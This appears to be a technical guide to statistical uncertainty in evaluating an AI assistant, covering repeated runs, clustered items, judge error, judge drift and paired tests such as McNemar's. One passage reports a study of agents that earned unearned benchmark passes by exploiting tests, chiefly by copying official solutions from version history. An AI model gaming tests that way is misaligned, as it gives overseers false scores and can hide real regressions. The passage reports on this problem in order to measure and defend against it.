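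If the number of runs is fixed, adding new items narrows a population interval more than repeating the same items does. Mustahsan and colleagues give an example with 400 runs, where the variance between items (B) is five times the variance between runs of the same item (W). Running 100 items four times each gives a standard error 68% lower than running ten items 40 times each.

New items also cost money to write and check. Zhou and colleagues calculate that the best number of runs per item is √(W/B × cost of an item / cost of a run). With the W/B of 0.28 from their data, repetition becomes worthwhile once an item costs more than about 3.5 times as much as a run, and an item that costs 100 times as much justifies about five runs. In a pipeline, however, the team writes an item once but runs it at every change, which spreads the cost of writing it. If the suite executes 100 times, that same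 item costs the equivalent of one run per execution, and the best number is one again.

Repeated runs are still useful. A fixed-suite interval needs at least two runs per item and narrows as the team adds more, so that with eight runs it is about half as wide as with two. A team also needs repeated runs to estimate its own ρ. In Zhou and colleagues' data, a pilot of two or three runs on half the problems estimated ρ on the other half with an average error of about 0.1. Extra runs help more when the team compares two versions on the same items, because much of the variation in difficulty between items then cancels out.

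Where feasible, Indeed recommends three or five runs per item. It tested five bootstrap methods for computing the interval on a simulated classifier with a true accuracy of 70% on 200 inputs, repeating the experiment 2,000 times. The best method resamples whole items and keeps each item's runs together. With five runs per item, its 95% intervals covered the true accuracy 95.2% of the time and were 5.9 points wide, compared with 12.7 points for one run. Also resampling the runs within each item counts the run-to-run noise roughly twice, which raised coverage to 98.9%, above the intended 95%.

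Taking the most common answer from each item's five runs reduced coverage to zero, because the interval then estimated the accuracy of a majority vote instead of a single run. For example, if a system with two possible answers is right 70% of the time, the majority of three runs is right 78% of the time. The 78% figure is correct only if the product itself takes a vote before it answers the customer. Counting an item as passed when any of its runs passes has the same problem.

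The interval halved in this simulation because the inputs hardly differed in difficulty and ρ was only 0.025, so real tests may benefit much less from repeated runs. On real multiple-choice questions, Indeed's estimates of ρ for the difference between two prompt styles ranged from about 0 to 0.89. At the top of that range, five runs narrowed the interval by only 3%. The simulations also used at least 100 inputs. For a small suite with a perfect score, the bootstrap interval has zero width however many times each item is run.

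### Temperature zero

Setting the temperature to zero is not a substitute for repeated runs. Even if it made every reply repeatable, which it does not on most servers, it would not make the score more precise for the population. In Miller's example, an item that passes 70% of the time at the normal temperature always passes at temperature zero, and one that passes 30% of the time always fails. The within-item variance W falls from 1/6 to 0, but the between-item variance B rises from 1/12 to 1/4. The variance of a single run therefore stays the same, and repeating the run can no longer reduce it.

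Wang compared pairs of models on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about short programs. At temperature 0.8, run-to-run noise was larger than the noise from the choice of questions. At 0.2, it was smaller, but the total noise was about the same.

Testing at temperature 0 can also shift the score. Miller shows that if item pass rates are spread evenly from one third to 1, the average rises from 67% to 75% when each item always gives its more likely result. Real shifts can be larger and in the opposite direction. In tests by Bjarnason and colleagues, one agent solved 31.4% of tasks at temperature 1 and 20.4% at temperature 0, with a standard deviation between runs of 1.0 points at both settings. If customers will use the product at temperature 1, a test at temperature 0 measures a configuration they won't use.

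### Related items

Five items about the same refund rule tend to pass or fail together, so they tell the team less than five items about different rules. Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces to Kish in 1965. If the suite consists of groups of m items and ρ is now the correlation between items in the same group, grouping multiplies the variance by

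1 + (m − 1)ρ

and the width of the interval by the square root of that. For groups of unequal size, the average size is a reasonable substitute for m.

If a team writes 100 items from 20 templates, five from each, and scores on items from the same template have a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3. The suite is then only as precise as about 33 independent items, and the correct interval is 73% wider than one that assumes all 100 items are independent.

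The same rule applies to repeated runs, with each item treated as a group of runs. In the example of 50 items run ten times, ρ is 0.44 and the design effect is 5, so the 500 runs give as much information as 100 independent results. A team can use this effective number in place of n in Wilson's formula and keep the formula's protection against limits that are too high. For a pass rate of 90%, the interval is 82.6% to 94.5%.

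Miller compared standard errors with and without a correction for groups on three public tests, using results from Anthropic's models. The last column of this table is calculated from the ratios.

| Test | Questions | Groups | Corrected / ordinary standard error | Equivalent independent questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (questions on text passages) | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | about 1,030 |
| MGSM (school mathematics in ten languages) | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | about 710 |
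| RACE-H (reading comprehension) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | about 2,890 |

DROP has nearly three times as many questions as RACE-H but measures a model less precisely, because it has about 16 questions per passage and a model's results on questions about the same passage are more alike than in RACE-H.

Automatically generated items can be worse. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of advice on maintaining industrial machines, has about 45 questions for each underlying rule, with a correlation of about 0.9 within each rule. The design effect is about 40, so the benchmark gives only as much information as roughly 130 independent questions. At a score of 75%, the ordinary interval is ±1.2 points and the corrected interval is ±7.5 points. A team that asks a language model to expand 20 real complaints into 1,000 test items can expect a similar loss of precision.

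Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested this effect by repeatedly drawing 100-problem suites from GSM-Symbolic, which contains many variants of each school mathematics template. The standard deviation of a small model's score was 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, 6.6 points with 20 templates and 9.2 with ten. The ordinary 95% interval stayed about 13.5 points wide, so its coverage fell from 99% to 51%.

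Topics that the team fixes in advance do not count as groups in this sense. Qiu also grouped the problems of another test, MATH-500, by subject and difficulty. The ordinary interval covered the true score only 58% of the time when the mix of subjects and levels changed from draw to draw, but 99% of the time when every draw had the same mix. If a support suite always contains 80 refund items, 70 order items and 50 cancellation items, the difference in difficulty between topics adds no uncertainty, but having several items from the same template or the same customer complaint does.

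### When there are few groups

The team can compute Miller's correction, the clustered standard error, without knowing ρ. For each group, the team subtracts the overall score from each item's result and adds up the differences. It then squares these group totals, sums the squares, takes the square root and divides by the number of items. If items in the same group tend to pass or fail together, the group totals are further from zero and the standard error is larger.

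The method is unreliable when there are few groups. With a single group, the differences always sum to zero, so the standard error is also zero. With two groups, the formula estimates the variation among all possible groups from only two totals, and the estimate is often too low.

Bowyer and colleagues simulated suites with 2, 6, 20 and 60 groups of five items. In small suites, the clustered intervals that Miller recommends for this kind of data contained the true pass rate less often than they should. Only a Bayesian model that represented the groups explicitly had the right coverage at every size. As in their test of single pass rates, the simulated data matched the Bayesian model's priors. They report that when the priors don't match, the model's coverage is generally still at least as good as the normal approximation's.

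Qiu found that the standard correction is weak on real results too. Resampling whole templates, the bootstrap version of a clustered standard error, gave coverage of 93% with 20 templates and 85% with ten. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks from 12 code repositories, resampling whole repositories gave coverage of 53% for suites of 40 tasks from two repositories and zero for suites from one.

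Qiu corrects for this by estimating ρ from other data and multiplying the width of the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. For GSM-Symbolic, estimating ρ from templates based on 15 other questions brought coverage to between 93% and 98%. The correction did not work for a score that counts a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeds, where coverage was as low as 76%. A product team can estimate ρ from the stored results of earlier versions, but it should allow for some error, because ρ for repositories ranged from 0.007 to 0.073 among the systems Qiu examined.

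### Statistical models of the whole suite

A team can also build the structure of the data into a statistical model. The generalized linear mixed models that Keller and colleagues propose jointly estimate each system's ability and each item's difficulty. The models work on the log-odds scale, ln(p/(1 − p)), which keeps every pass rate p between 0 and 1. Such models usually assume that item difficulties follow a normal distribution.

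Keller and colleagues fitted these models to results from 22 language models on three benchmarks. In the GPQA-Diamond results that NIST published, the estimates of generalized accuracy were similar to simple averages, but their intervals were narrower, even than those for averages over several runs per question. The extra precision comes from the added assumptions, and NIST claims it only for statistical models that fit the data well. Difficulty is not normally distributed in a suite where 190 items nearly always pass and ten nearly always fail. The method allows some checks of its assumptions.

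It can also show where the variation comes from. The tested systems averaged about 83% on two reasoning tasks, one with word problems about small tables and one about the validity of logical arguments. On the table task, the systems were more consistent on each question, and the questions differed more in difficulty. A developer would therefore look for the hard questions in the table task and for the cause of the inconsistency in the logic task.

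Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) use hierarchical Bayesian models in *HiBayES*, a framework from the UK AI Security Institute. In these models, the pass rates of related groups come from a common distribution, so the estimate for a group with little data also uses results from the other groups. Luettgau and colleagues recommend this especially for tests with fewer than 20 results each, where they consider the usual methods unreliable.

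Luettgau and colleagues give an example in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 47% on 1,257 coding items and 84% on 6,768 reasoning items. The simple average over all items is about 78%. Their hierarchical model puts overall performance midway between the two domain scores, and they say the simple average overstates it. The disagreement is about which quantity to estimate. If users ask five reasoning questions for every coding question, they will get correct answers about 78% of the time.

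As written in the paper, the model's prior gives a 95% probability that the spread between domains is below 0.2 on the log-odds scale, or about three points near a pass rate of 80%. The two domains turned out to be 37 points apart, and thousands of items were enough to outweigh the prior. With 15 items per domain, the prior would have pulled the two estimates most of the way together, which would hide the problem from a team whose refund answers had just become much worse.

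For each fit, the software draws thousands of samples in four parallel chains, and an analyst also has to confirm that the chains agree before trusting the result. That effort is reasonable for an occasional study of a suite, but hard to justify in a gate that runs on every code change.

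## Errors made by the grader

A confidence interval covers only sampling error. If the grader errs more often in one direction than the other, adding test items narrows the interval around the wrong score.

Suppose the support assistant's grader is a language model, often called a judge, that passes 95% of good answers and 20% of bad ones. If 90% of the assistant's answers are good, the judge passes 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.20 = 87.5% of all answers. With 20,000 items, the 95% interval would run from about 87% to 88% and would almost never include the true rate of 90%.

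If the share of good answers falls from 90% to 80%, the judge's pass rate falls only from 87.5% to 80%, so a true drop of 10 points is measured as 7.5. The number of items needed to detect a drop is inversely proportional to the square of its size. The team therefore needs about 1.8 times as many items as it would with an error-free judge, or about 1.9 times after allowing for the slightly larger spread in the judge's scores.

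Two error rates determine the distortion. Sensitivity is the share of good answers that the grader passes, here 95%, and specificity is the share of bad answers that it fails, here 80%. On average,

observed pass rate = J × true pass rate + (1 − specificity)

where J, known as Youden's index, is sensitivity + specificity − 1. J is 0.75 in the example, so every true difference shrinks by a quarter. The observed rate is too low when the true rate is above 80% and too high when it is below.

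*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) simulated a judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity on 1,000 items, using 21 true pass rates between 0 and 1 and 10,000 repetitions for each. The ordinary 95% interval almost never contained the true rate, except at the few rates where the judge's false passes and false failures cancelled out.

### Correcting with the grader's error rates

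If the team knows the error rates, it can solve the equation for the true pass rate:

true pass rate = (observed pass rate + specificity − 1) / J

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. For the new version's 172 passes out of 200, it gives (0.86 + 0.80 − 1) / 0.75 = 88%. Applying the same formula to the limits of the Wilson interval changes it from 80.5%–90.1% to 80.7%–93.5%. Dividing by J makes the interval a third wider.

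In practice, the team has to estimate the error rates from answers that people have also graded. These estimates can be rough. In an example from *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, a measured sensitivity of 88% has a Wilson interval of 84% to 91% if it comes from 300 positive cases, but 72% to 96% if it comes from 30. The interval for the pass rate has to include this uncertainty. Write r for the observed rate, p for the corrected one, s for the sensitivity measured on g good answers, and f for the specificity measured on b bad ones. Then

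variance = [ r(1 − r)/n + p² s(1 − s)/g + (1 − p)² f(1 − f)/b ] / J²

Lee and colleagues add a few imaginary results to each count, much as Agresti and Coull do, so that the interval also works for small samples. Suppose staff grade 60 answers as good and 40 as bad, and the judge passes 57 of the good answers and fails 32 of the bad. The interval for the assistant's pass rate then runs from 78.6% to 99.2%, more than twice as wide as the uncorrected one.

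Running the judge on more items would not narrow the interval much. Even with unlimited items, it would be about 16 points wide, because the 100 human labels limit its precision. If staff instead graded 100 random answers without the judge and found 88 good, Wilson's interval would be only 13 points wide.

Lee and colleagues worked out when this correction beats human grading alone. If sensitivity and specificity are equal and the true pass rate is 90%, both must be at least 93% by their formula. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection of people's votes between pairs of model replies, was accurate enough. On an easier benchmark, AlpacaEval, even the small model GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

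The correction can also fail completely. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), one specificity estimate was based on three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge in a live product caught only about a fifth of known defects. It flagged nothing in one batch, so the corrected estimate was zero defects, although human reviewers had confirmed 23.

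### Prediction-powered inference

The correction by error rates uses the human labels only to estimate how often the judge is wrong. If staff label a random sample of answers, the labels also provide a direct estimate of the pass rate. Prediction-powered inference (Angelopoulos et al., 2023) uses the labels for both purposes.

Suppose the judge grades 1,000 of the assistant's answers and passes 86%. Staff then grade a random 100 of them without seeing the judge's verdicts, and find 88 good and 12 bad. The judge failed four of the good answers and passed two of the bad ones, so its pass rate on these 100 is 86%, two points too low. The team estimates the judge's bias as −2 points and subtracts it from the score on the other 900 answers, which is also 86%, to get 88%.

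The interval has to allow for chance in both steps. The variance used to calculate it is r(1 − r)/n for the n = 900 answers that only the judge graded, plus v/m for the m = 100 that staff also graded. Here v is the variance of the difference between the judge's verdict and the staff's, which is −1 for a good answer the judge failed, +1 for a bad answer it passed, and 0 when the two agree.

A refinement called PPI++ multiplies the judge's contribution by a weight, which the team estimates from the data. The weight is near 1 for an accurate judge with many extra answers to grade, and near 0 for a useless one. In this example it is 0.62. With normal approximations throughout, the methods compare as follows:

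| Method | Estimate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's score, uncorrected | 86% | ±2.2 points |
| 100 human labels alone | 88% | ±6.4 points |
| Correction by error rates | 88% | ±6.5 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 88% | ±5.3 points |
| PPI++ | 88% | ±4.5 points |

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that this order of the three corrections holds in general for large samples and imperfect judges. It also tests the methods on Chatbot Arena votes for three pairs of models, with human labels for a random 10% of each set. The uncorrected 90% intervals had coverage as low as 0%. PPI++ intervals had close to the intended coverage and were 27 to 30 points wide, compared with 76 to 96 points for the correction by error rates.

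Those PPI++ intervals were still no narrower than intervals from the human labels alone. By the textbook formula, the 41 to 49 human labels would give widths of 23 to 26 points. The judges agreed with people too rarely to narrow the intervals.

### Reusing human labels for a new version

A team that releases every week may want to label one set of answers and reuse it for every later version. Whether this works depends on what stays constant between versions.

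Prediction-powered inference works only if the judge's average bias is the same on the labelled set as on the full test, and that bias changes with the pass rate. The judge in the example scores about two points too low when 88% of answers are good, but 7.5 points too high when half are. If half the answers in the labelled set are bad, perhaps because somebody assembled it to study the judge's mistakes, the method corrects a score of 86% to 78.5% when the true score is 88%. Correcting by the judge's error rates still gives 88%, which is why Lee and colleagues prefer it.

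Their argument depends on the judge having the same error rates on every version's answers. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this by comparing two models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 points better. The judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at grading Gemma's answers, with a J of 0.09 compared with 0.38 for Qwen's, and its uncorrected scores put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with one shared set of error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval that excluded zero. The shared correction increased the error because it divides any mismatch in error rates by a small J. With separate labels for each model, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead at 14.9 points.

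Two versions of one assistant usually resemble each other more than Gemma and Qwen do, but a prompt change can still alter a feature that affects the judge's scores. Arawjo constructed an example in which a new prompt shortens feedback and raises its true score by 1.5 points out of 25, but the judge is biased towards long answers. The new prompt is 0.08 points worse on the judge's scores. After correction with 15 human labels for each version, the estimated improvement is 1.43 points, with an interval of 0.53 to 2.32. The safest course for a release decision is therefore to label both versions' answers to a fresh random sample of items.

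### How good a judge must be

Many teams measure a judge's agreement with people and, if it is high, treat the judge's scores as human scores. Arawjo simulated this practice on pairs of equally good systems, where a test should report a difference only 5% of the time. For rating scales, such as scores from 1 to 5, false positives were most common when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, which researchers usually call "almost perfect". The false positive rate returned to 5% only when agreement was above 0.99.

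A likely explanation is that high agreement means the judge's scores contain little random noise, so even a slight bias towards one system's style can look like a real difference between the systems.

For pass/fail grades, higher agreement lowers the risk of false positives but doesn't remove it. The usual measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. In one of Arawjo's simulations, a grader with a kappa of 0.81 still produced false positives about 37% of the time.

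Arawjo also uses real essays to show that a test on model scores can find a difference that human grades don't support. Six models graded 860 essays on four topics, and their average score had a kappa of 0.66 with human graders on a sample of 30 essays per topic. A standard test on the models' scores found a significant difference between topics (p ≈ 0.0002), but the human grades for all 860 essays showed none. Arawjo then drew 300 samples of human labels and applied prediction-powered inference to each. The corrected test reported a difference in 5% of the draws, the expected false positive rate at the 5% significance level.

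He concludes that teams should correct a judge's scores however high the agreement is. How much the judge then adds depends on ρ², the squared correlation between its grades and the human ones (a different ρ from the one for related items). With L human labels among N graded answers, the result is about as precise as

L / (1 − ρ²(1 − L/N))

human labels alone. In the example of 1,000 answers, ρ² is 0.54, so the 100 labels do the work of 196. Arawjo recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4, which corresponds to a kappa of about 0.6 and makes each label worth roughly one and a half. Below 0.2, he considers a judge too poor to use. The best of the judges in Chen and colleagues' test was at about that level.

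A judge also becomes less useful as the product improves. With a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 80%, ρ² is 0.49 when 88% of answers are good, but 0.24 when 97% are. A judge that worked well on an early prototype may therefore add little to a regression suite whose pass rate should stay near 100%.

Arawjo sets a minimum of 15 human labels per version and advises at least 30. Staff need to choose the answers at random and avoid using the same labels to improve the judge's prompt, since that would make the judge's errors look smaller than they are. Perfect agreement on a small sample is also misleading. If the judge matches people on all 30 answers, the estimated bias and its spread are both zero, so the correction makes no allowance for the judge's errors. The Wald interval has the same problem with perfect scores, and Arawjo suggests a similar remedy, adding two imaginary answers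 on which the judge errs once in each direction.

### Programs that pass bad work

Programmatic graders don't favour long answers, but they check only the conditions somebody thought to include. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) audited 3,810 runs in which an agent received full credit on one of five benchmarks. It calls a pass "unearned" if the agent did not solve the intended task, and calls the share of such passes the integrity gap. Some graders were merely too weak. In one case, an agent passed despite putting its tests in a new file when the task required an existing one.

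In other cases, the agent deliberately exploited the test. On SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming tasks, the most common method was to find the official solution in the project's version history and copy it. Luo and colleagues counted a task as violated if any passing run exploited the test. The share of passed tasks with a violation rose from 24% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 73% for Claude Fable 5, then fell to 11% for Fable 5.1. Among OpenAI's models, it rose from 2% for GPT-5.1 to 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol, then fell to 0% for GPT-6 Astra.

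These figures do not measure the models' honesty, because access to the version history and the internet differed between tests. Language models also did most of the auditing, with little human validation. Two of the researchers labelled 39 runs and agreed on the exact category for 31. The automated audit matched their labels on all 31, but these were presumably the clearer cases, and a perfect score on 31 runs is consistent with a true accuracy of 89%.

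The main danger for a release gate is that a new model may find a shortcut the old one missed. If the true pass rate falls from 90% to 80%, but the new model uses a shortcut to pass half of the tasks it can't solve, the observed rate stays at 90%. Suites that have an agent redo past work, like the one in Anthropic's guide, run this risk if the copy of the code includes its later history.

Blocking the command that the agent used is not enough to remove the shortcut. After one such repair, the recorded exploit no longer worked, but in one of seven new attempts the agent found another copy of the hidden test. Luo and colleagues therefore run fresh attempts after each repair and audit any new passes.

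### When the judge changes

If different judges grade the old and new versions, the difference in grading can look like a regression or hide one. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay scoring, all five changes to the judge's model version shifted how severely it graded, but newer versions were not consistently stricter or more lenient.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared neighbouring versions of three open models as judges of the same research proposals. The newer Qwen model was more lenient by about a third of a standard deviation. The newer Mistral model gave 93% of proposals the same score, and 59% of the proposals in the top 30% changed. It still wrote a specific assessment of each proposal, so a developer reading a few would have noticed nothing wrong. Developers can correct for a shift in the average, but not for scores that no longer distinguish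 good proposals from bad ones. Zhang and Yang recommend testing a new judge with about 200 calls on known examples before relying on it.

The simplest protection is to store the old version's answers and have the same judge grade both sets. When the team replaces the judge, it can measure the new judge's error rates on the existing human-labelled answers.

Providers sometimes update a model without notice. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, proposes regularly having the current judge regrade a fixed set of human-labelled answers. A change in the product can't affect those grades, so a shift in them must come from the judge. In Li's tests, this method detected an update of a Gemini judge in all 60 runs and never attributed it to the product. A common alternative, repeating an ordinary significance test after every new result, raised a false alarm in 75% of the runs where nothing had changed.

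## Comparing a new version with the old one

The support assistant's old version passed 180 of 200 items and the new version passed 172. Wilson's formula gives an interval of 85.1% to 93.4% for the old version and 80.5% to 90.1% for the new one. The overlap between these intervals does not show that the four-point drop could easily be chance, although that may be true. Many people would draw that conclusion from the overlap alone.

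### Why overlap is a poor test

Two intervals stop overlapping only when the gap between the scores exceeds the sum of their margins. This standard is too strict, because random error seldom raises one score and lowers the other by that much in the same test. For independent scores, the standard error of the difference is √(SE₁² + SE₂²), which is smaller than SE₁ + SE₂. If two versions are equally good and their standard errors are equal, their 95% intervals fail to overlap only about 0.6% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. Separate intervals are therefore good evidence that the versions differ, but overlap does little to rule out a difference.

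The textbook margins of error for the two versions are 4.2 and 4.8 points, so their confidence intervals would stop overlapping only if the score dropped by about 9 points. If the two scores were independent, the margin of error for their difference would be 6.4 points. That is still too wide here, because both versions ran on the same items.

*Medical Specialty Prediction from Bangla Patient Narratives* (2026) gives a real example with 546 test cases. The intervals for two models, Gemini and Grok, overlapped. But Gemini alone was right on 17 cases and Grok alone on six, a split that would occur by chance only 3.5% of the time if the models were equally good. (The result was no longer significant after a correction for testing four pairs of models.)

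A stored baseline causes the opposite mistake. If the pipeline compares each new version with a fixed 90%, it ignores the sampling error in that score, which is an estimate from 200 items. The margin of error then appears to be 4.8 points, but the correct margin is 6.4 points if the 90% came from a different set of items.

### What pairing removes

Some items are hard for both versions, and a suite with many hard items lowers both scores. This shared difficulty cancels out in a paired comparison, which looks at the difference between the two versions on each item. Miller gives the variance of the average difference as

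[Var(old) + Var(new) − 2 Cov(x_old, x_new)] / n

Var(old) and Var(new) are the variances of single results, and x is each version's long-run pass rate on an item. The covariance measures how much the two versions tend to pass and fail the same items. If their pass rates are uncorrelated across items, the covariance is zero and pairing has no effect.

Testing both versions on the same items cancels the differences between items but not the run-to-run noise, because each version is run separately. If both versions have the same pass rate on every item, the variance of the difference between their scores falls from 2(B + W)/n to 2W/n, where B is again the variance between items and W the variance within them. Running each version K times on each item then divides the remaining variance by K.

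With one run per version, the calculation needs only the items that changed. Each item counts as 1 if the new version lost it, −1 if the new version gained it, and 0 otherwise. The support assistant lost 14 items and gained six, so the variance of these values is 20/200 − (8/200)² = 0.0984. Dividing by 200 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 2.2 points and a margin of 4.3. The interval for the drop runs from −0.3 to 8.3 points, compared with −2.4 to 10.4 for the unpaired calculation. (A negative drop is an improvement.)

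The two versions' results have a correlation of 0.54, so pairing cuts the variance by slightly more than half. An unpaired comparison would need about 430 items per version for the same precision. Miller gives an example of two models whose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and have a correlation of 0.5. He reports that pairing cuts the variance by one third, but his formula gives one half.

Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, measured how much pairing reduces the number of items needed, using five open models of seven to eight billion parameters on four public benchmarks. Across the 40 resulting pairs, the median reduction was a factor of 2.15 (range 1.33 to 5.39). (He attributes the unpaired formula to Miller, whose own sample-size formula is paired.) Among the ten leading models on another benchmark, MMLU-Pro, the correlation between models adjacent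 in the ranking ranged from 0.45 to 0.99. Two versions of one product will often be near the upper end, unless their results vary a lot from run to run.

Pairing requires no extra test runs if the pipeline has stored every item's result. If it has stored only the total score, it can calculate only the unpaired margin.

### McNemar's test

McNemar's test, published in 1947, checks whether the numbers of gains and losses among the changed items differ by more than chance would explain. If the versions are equally good, a changed item is as likely to be a loss as a gain. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), a paper on a Yiddish language model, describes the exact version of the test, which drops the items that both models got right or both got wrong and treats the rest like coin tosses.

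The support assistant has 20 changed items. A fair coin tossed 20 times has a 5.8% chance of landing heads 14 or more times. This is the one-sided p-value, which suits a gate that only checks for regressions. The two-sided p-value, which also counts equally lopsided results in the new version's favour, is 11.5%. Neither is below the usual 5% threshold.

The p-value does not depend on how many items stayed the same. Fourteen losses and six gains give a p-value of 5.8% whether the suite has 200 items or 2,000, though in the larger suite the drop is only 0.4 points. A report should therefore give the two counts and the size of the drop with a confidence interval. *A, B, C, or Stable?* (2026), a study of multiple-choice tests, lists how many questions each method "broke" and "fixed". A developer can also read the items that changed, and often learns more about the cause from them than from the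 p-value.

The exact test can't reach significance when the two versions' results differ on only a few items. Four losses and no gains give a one-sided p-value of 6.25%, so a gate at the 5% level would release that version no matter how small the suite is.

The exact test is also stricter than its nominal 5% level. With 20 changed items, it reports a regression at 15 or more losses, which happens by chance 2.1% of the time. Lowering the threshold to 14 would raise that rate to 5.8%, slightly over the limit. The mid-p version compensates for such jumps by counting only half the probability of the observed result. For 14 losses, it gives a p-value of 3.9% one-sided and 7.8% two-sided.

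So the same data show a regression at the 5% level by the one-sided mid-p test, but not by the exact test. A team that picks the test after seeing the result can get either answer. Kotawala found a similar split on a benchmark of 10,042 questions, where one model led another by 0.46 points. The large-sample version of McNemar's test gave p = 0.049 and the exact version gave 0.054, which are practically the same evidence.

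Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, compared the error rates and power of several versions of the test by complete enumeration and concluded that the mid-p and large-sample versions are better than the exact one. Arawjo also recommends mid-p for small suites. In his simulations of two-sided tests at the 5% level, mid-p raised false alarms 1.9% of the time on artificial data and 3.2% on samples of real benchmark results, compared with 1.0% and 1.7% for the exact test. It detected real differences in 33% of artificial cases, compared with 28% for the exact test. Mid-p's false alarm rate reached 8.7% in its worst setting, though some of the excess over 5% is probably noise because each setting had only 300 repetitions. Kotawala put the exact test's loss of power at only about three percentage points for 500 items.

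The one-sided mid-p value also has a Bayesian interpretation. Suppose that, before the test, every share of losses among the changed items seemed equally likely. After 14 losses and six gains, the probability that the true share is below one half is exactly the mid-p value, 3.9%. With this uniform prior, the probability that the new version is worse is therefore 96%. A team whose edits usually make little difference should start from a prior concentrated near one half, which would make that probability lower.

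These calculations assume that the items are independent. If five of the 14 losses came from one refund template, counting them as one would leave ten losses and six gains, with an exact one-sided p-value of 23%. When there are enough groups, Miller's clustered standard error properly handles correlation between items, using item differences in place of item scores.

### Scores with partial credit

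McNemar's test needs a single pass or fail result for each item from each version, so it does not fit scores out of ten or pass rates averaged over several runs of each item. For these, a team can use a sign-flip permutation test, such as the one in *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing models.

The test takes the difference in score on each item. If the two versions are interchangeable, each difference was equally likely to have the opposite sign. The test counts how many of the possible combinations of signs give an average at least as bad as the observed one. Suppose six answers are each graded out of ten, and the new version scores 3, 2, 2, 1 and 1 points lower on five of them and 1 point higher on the sixth. The total is −8, and four of the 64 combinations of signs give −8 or lower, so the one-sided p-value is 4/64, or 6.25%.

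*evalci* goes through every combination of signs for up to 12 items and draws combinations at random for larger suites. On pass/fail results, the sign-flip test gives the same answer as the exact McNemar test. For partial credit, Arawjo prefers the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which replaces the differences with their ranks. In his simulations, the two tests were about equally powerful on continuous scores, but on ratings from 1 to 5, Wilcoxon detected 47% of real differences and the sign-flip test 43%.

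### Intervals for the difference

The paired normal interval has the same weakness as the Wald interval for a single score. If no item's result changes between versions, the interval has zero width, which wrongly implies that the versions are certain to be equal. Bootstrap intervals don't solve this problem. In Arawjo's simulations on artificial pass/fail data, the ordinary bootstrap interval for a difference had coverage of 63% at 15 items and 89% at 100.

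Bonett and Price repaired the normal interval in 2012 by adding one imaginary loss and one imaginary gain. With d = (lost − gained)/(n + 2) and s = (lost + gained + 2)/(n + 2), the interval is

d ± 1.96 × √((s − d²)/(n + 2))

For the support assistant, d is 8/202 and s is 22/202, so the interval for the drop runs from −0.6 to 8.5 points. If no item's result had changed, the interval would run from −1.4 to 1.4 points. With only 20 items and no changed results, it would run from −12.6 to 12.6 points.

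Newcombe's interval combines the Wilson limits of the two separate scores. Let the old version's pass rate be r₁ with limits L₁ and U₁, the new version's r₂ with limits L₂ and U₂, and let φ be the correlation between their results. In its simplest form, the lower limit for the drop is

(r₁ − r₂) − √[ (r₁ − L₁)² + (U₂ − r₂)² − 2φ(r₁ − L₁)(U₂ − r₂) ]

The upper limit adds a similar square root, with U₁ − r₁ and r₂ − L₂ in place of the other two distances. Pairing narrows the interval through the last term under the root.

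| Method | 95% interval for the drop, in points |
|---|---|
| Two independent scores, normal approximation | −2.4 to 10.4 |
| Paired, normal approximation | −0.3 to 8.3 |
| Newcombe | −0.4 to 8.7 |
| Bonett–Price | −0.6 to 8.5 |

At 200 items with 20 changes, the three paired methods give nearly the same two-sided intervals, all of which include zero. The one-sided 95% lower limit by Bonett and Price's method is a drop of 0.2 points, just above zero, which agrees with the one-sided mid-p test. The new version is probably worse, but the drop could be negligible or more than eight points. Whether to ship it depends on the largest drop the team has decided to tolerate.

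### The Bayesian alternative

Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian model for paired comparisons. It assumes that each version has a hidden score on each item, drawn from a normal distribution, and passes the item if that score is above zero. The two versions' scores on an item are correlated. The priors are uniform, between 0 and 1 for each pass rate and between −1 and 1 for the correlation. The software draws 10,000 combinations of these three values from the prior and weights each one by how probable it makes the four counts in the table of results. The interval is the middle 95% of the weighted differences between the pass rates.

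In their simulations with 3, 10, 30 and 100 items, this model had close to the intended coverage, while the normal approximation and the bootstrap fell well short in small suites. As in their other experiments, they drew the simulated data from the model's own prior, so half of the pairs had a negative correlation, which would be strange for two versions of one product. They also did not compare the paired interval with Newcombe's or Bonett and Price's, so the experiment shows only that the Bayesian model beats the weakest alternatives.

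Arawjo included all of these methods. Across his artificial data sets, the results for suites of 15 to 100 items were as follows:

| Method | Average coverage | Worst coverage | Average width, in points | Real differences detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonett–Price | 97.9% | 91.7% | 26.1 | 20% |
| Newcombe | 97.8% | 91.0% | 27.4 | 23% |
| Bayesian paired model | 97.4% | 89.0% | 26.7 | 24% |

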